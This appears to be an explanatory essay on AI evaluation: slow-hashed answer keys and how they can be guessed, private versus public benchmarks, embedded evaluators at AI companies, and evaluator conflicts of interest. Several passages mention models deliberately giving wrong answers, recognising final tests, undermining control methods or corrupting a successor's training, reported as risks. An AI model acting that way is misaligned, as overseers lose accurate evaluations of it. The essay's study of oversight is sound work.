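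People can still guess a hashed answer. If the answer is "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Bricman's remedy is a deliberately slow hashing method, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. That is no trouble for someone checking a single answer, but the time adds up for someone trying thousands.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Time to try them all on one core |
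|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| A year from 1900 to 2026 | 127 | About 2 hours |
| A name from a list of 10,000 chemicals | 10,000 | About 7 days |
| Eight random letters | 209 billion | About 400,000 years |

An attacker with 1,000 cores could get through the list of chemicals in ten minutes. Bricman also combines each answer with its question before hashing, so an attacker can't hash a list of likely answers once and reuse the hashes for every question.

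AI models make guessing easier. If a model gives the right answer once in 100 tries, an attacker can collect a few hundred of its answers and hash them all within hours. Bricman replies that such a model already has part of the knowledge, so the hash was protecting less than it seemed to. That may be true, but the attacker still learns which answer is correct.

Answers must also match exactly. "Aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" name the same drug but have completely different hashes, so the method suits questions with one obscure and precisely worded answer. It can't mark an essay or a plan. Hashing keeps dangerous answers from the public, but because the questions are public, a determined developer could still hire experts to answer them and train a model on the results. Bricman adds that the method can't detect a model that knows an answer and deliberately gives a wrong one.

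### Public design, private questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's *content* private and making its *design* public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is an account of what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does so.

The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam in the US, keeps the questions in current use confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. NIST has tested face-recognition systems on images their developers never see, and publishes detailed reports of the results. AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people, because a student remembers only a few questions, while an AI company's service receives the full text of every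 question and could store it.

Truong and colleagues also cite economic research on why hiding the scoring rules can help. If a developer knows that programming counts for 90% of a score and safety for 10%, it will probably work mostly on programming. If the evaluator instead announces that a coin toss will decide which of the two counts for 90%, a cautious developer has a reason to work on both. The theory assumes that the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

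### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Publishing a test's design won't help anyone notice that the answer to a particular question is wrong. Chandra and colleagues found the errors in their physics solutions because they could take the model's work back to the experts. If a test is completely secret, only the people who run it can do this, and they may see no reason to.

Such errors can change which model comes first. Suppose 5% of the answers in a hidden key are wrong. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong, will score about 93%. A weaker model that answers 97% correctly where the key is right, but gives the key's wrong answer on half of the rest, will score almost 95%. If the test were public, the first model's developer could point out the faulty answers, but with a hidden test the developer sees only that its model came second.

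Secrecy can also hide bias. Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation might run a private benchmark while selling services to the companies it ranks. Outsiders could not tell whether the benchmark's questions favoured paying clients.

Hidden results are also less useful for fixing problems. If a developer learns that its model gave dangerous answers to 3% of the prompts, but not which ones, it has little information about what to fix. The evaluator can release some examples, but those prompts are then no longer secret.

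An evaluator could reduce these problems by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole test before using it, and releasing the questions once it retires them. Outsiders could then look for errors and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results. But any corrections would come after people had acted on the scores. In the meantime, the evaluator could let a second organisation inspect the questions in confidence, although the public would then have to trust that organisation as well.

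### Evaluators who work inside the company

Evaluators may be unable to interpret the results of even a good secret test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. The drawing is less impressive once one learns that people have posted many such drawings of animals online. Evaluators can't judge how much of it was new without knowing what was in the training data, which only the developer can tell them.

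In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed the idea of *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every place the model runs. The model may also recognise the final tests.

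Apollo Research also argues that an outsider can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. An embedded evaluator would then protect secrets as an enclave does, but through an agreement instead of encryption. However, the public can't check such a conclusion any more easily than it can check a secret test, and an evaluator, unlike an enclave, could be swayed by a job offer.

The first arrangements have been limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

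One of the four, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models undermine the methods meant to control them. The evaluators will examine training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits on access. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. A report that found no problems would mean much less if readers didn't know where the evaluators had been unable to look.

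Access alone doesn't guarantee useful findings, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators with a staff pass and many internal documents could still see only what the company chose to write down. To learn something the company doesn't control, they need to run their own experiments, choose which records to examine and question staff privately. Apollo Research accepts much of this, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

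### Conditions for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has proposed rules for these arrangements in an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

- The evaluators control what they publish and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
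- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- The evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies may remove sensitive details, but only for limited reasons and within a time limit.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators can count on continued funding.
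- The evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, apart from customers' private data.

The first condition would still let a company pay an evaluator a flat fee. The fee wouldn't depend on the findings, but whether the evaluator got another contract might. The letter partly addresses this by calling for secure funding and protection from lawsuits, but it doesn't explain how an evaluator that criticises a company could ensure it was invited back.

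A company can change what the public hears by choosing which evaluators to invite back. Suppose it starts with 100 honest evaluators. Half are strict and report a serious problem in 60% of their assessments, and half are lenient and report one in 20%. After each round, the company drops half of the evaluators who reported a serious problem and keeps everyone else. After five rounds, about 8 strict evaluators and 30 lenient ones remain. The share of assessments that report a serious problem falls from 40% to 29%, even though the models are no safer and nobody has changed a finding to please the company.

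Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe the more familiar worry that evaluators who depend on a company's resources will avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. They argue that independent evaluation requires freedom to judge and publish, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep going. An evaluator can have one of these without the others. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

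Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects and three international exercises and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources it ran on were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition, which counts dependence on a provider as a lack of independence. Still, the finding applies to the double-blind pilot, where the evaluators kept their prompts secret but could repeat the test only if Google agreed to supply the model again.

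### Job offers and shareholdings

Evaluators' finances and careers have attracted the sharpest criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces connections between AI companies and the Forum's members. According to Bak-Coleman, wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that checked on those companies.

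Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and belongs to the same circle. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist but not that they changed any particular finding, and says the concern is the structure and its legitimacy rather than individuals' intentions.

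*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. One of its questions is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The truthful answer can be no even if an evaluator left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. When METR assessed Anthropic before Anthropic's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks about a job there, and the answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the assessment's published disclosures, but the standard question had not covered them.

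Scientific journals address conflicts of interest through disclosure. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an article's submission. A similar rule for evaluators would tell readers about former AI company employees without banning them. A ban could exclude many qualified people, since much of the field's expertise comes from AI companies.

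AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. A year and a half later, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

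### How either kind of independence can fail alone

Enclaves and secret prompts protect an evaluator's *independence of information*, meaning that the developer doesn't control how it gets its evidence. Rules about jobs, shares and funding protect its *independence of interest*, meaning that it has nothing to gain from reaching a particular verdict. An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the other.

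Suppose a well-informed evaluator with no conflicts would approve 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the same rates as the careful reviewer in the first section. Compare this with two other evaluators of equal skill:

- A professor has no connection with the company, but the company decides what the professor sees. Three times in four it supplies only reassuring records, and the professor approves the model.
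- A consultant sees everything but hopes to be hired by the company, and keeps quiet about three in four of the problems that seem to call for rejection.

The professor and the consultant each approve 98.8% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Their approval has a worth of only about 1.2, the same as that of a reviewer who defers to the AI on three answers in four. Giving the professor the right to choose which records to examine would solve the professor's problem, but wider access wouldn't help with the consultant, who already sees everything. A strict rule against job offers would improve only the consultant's reports.

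Much like the professor, the court's expert in the Mayfield fingerprint case had no stake in the verdict but also no independent view of the evidence. The double-blind pilot has a milder form of the opposite weakness, because some of the people who assessed it had a stake in the result. Its design kept the prompts from Google, but half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report on how well they were protected list Google as an employer or affiliation. They are open about the pilot's limitations, but an outside team's failed attempt to break into the enclave would be better evidence that it was secure.

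The longer evaluators work inside a company, the more they learn, but they may also have more to lose by offending it, which can make it harder to stay impartial. Apollo Research suggests that specialist evaluators could work across several developers. Its main reason is to build expertise, but the arrangement would also prevent any single company from cutting off all of an evaluator's access or income. Several competing companies would have to accept outside assessment as normal, and keep accepting it after a bad report.
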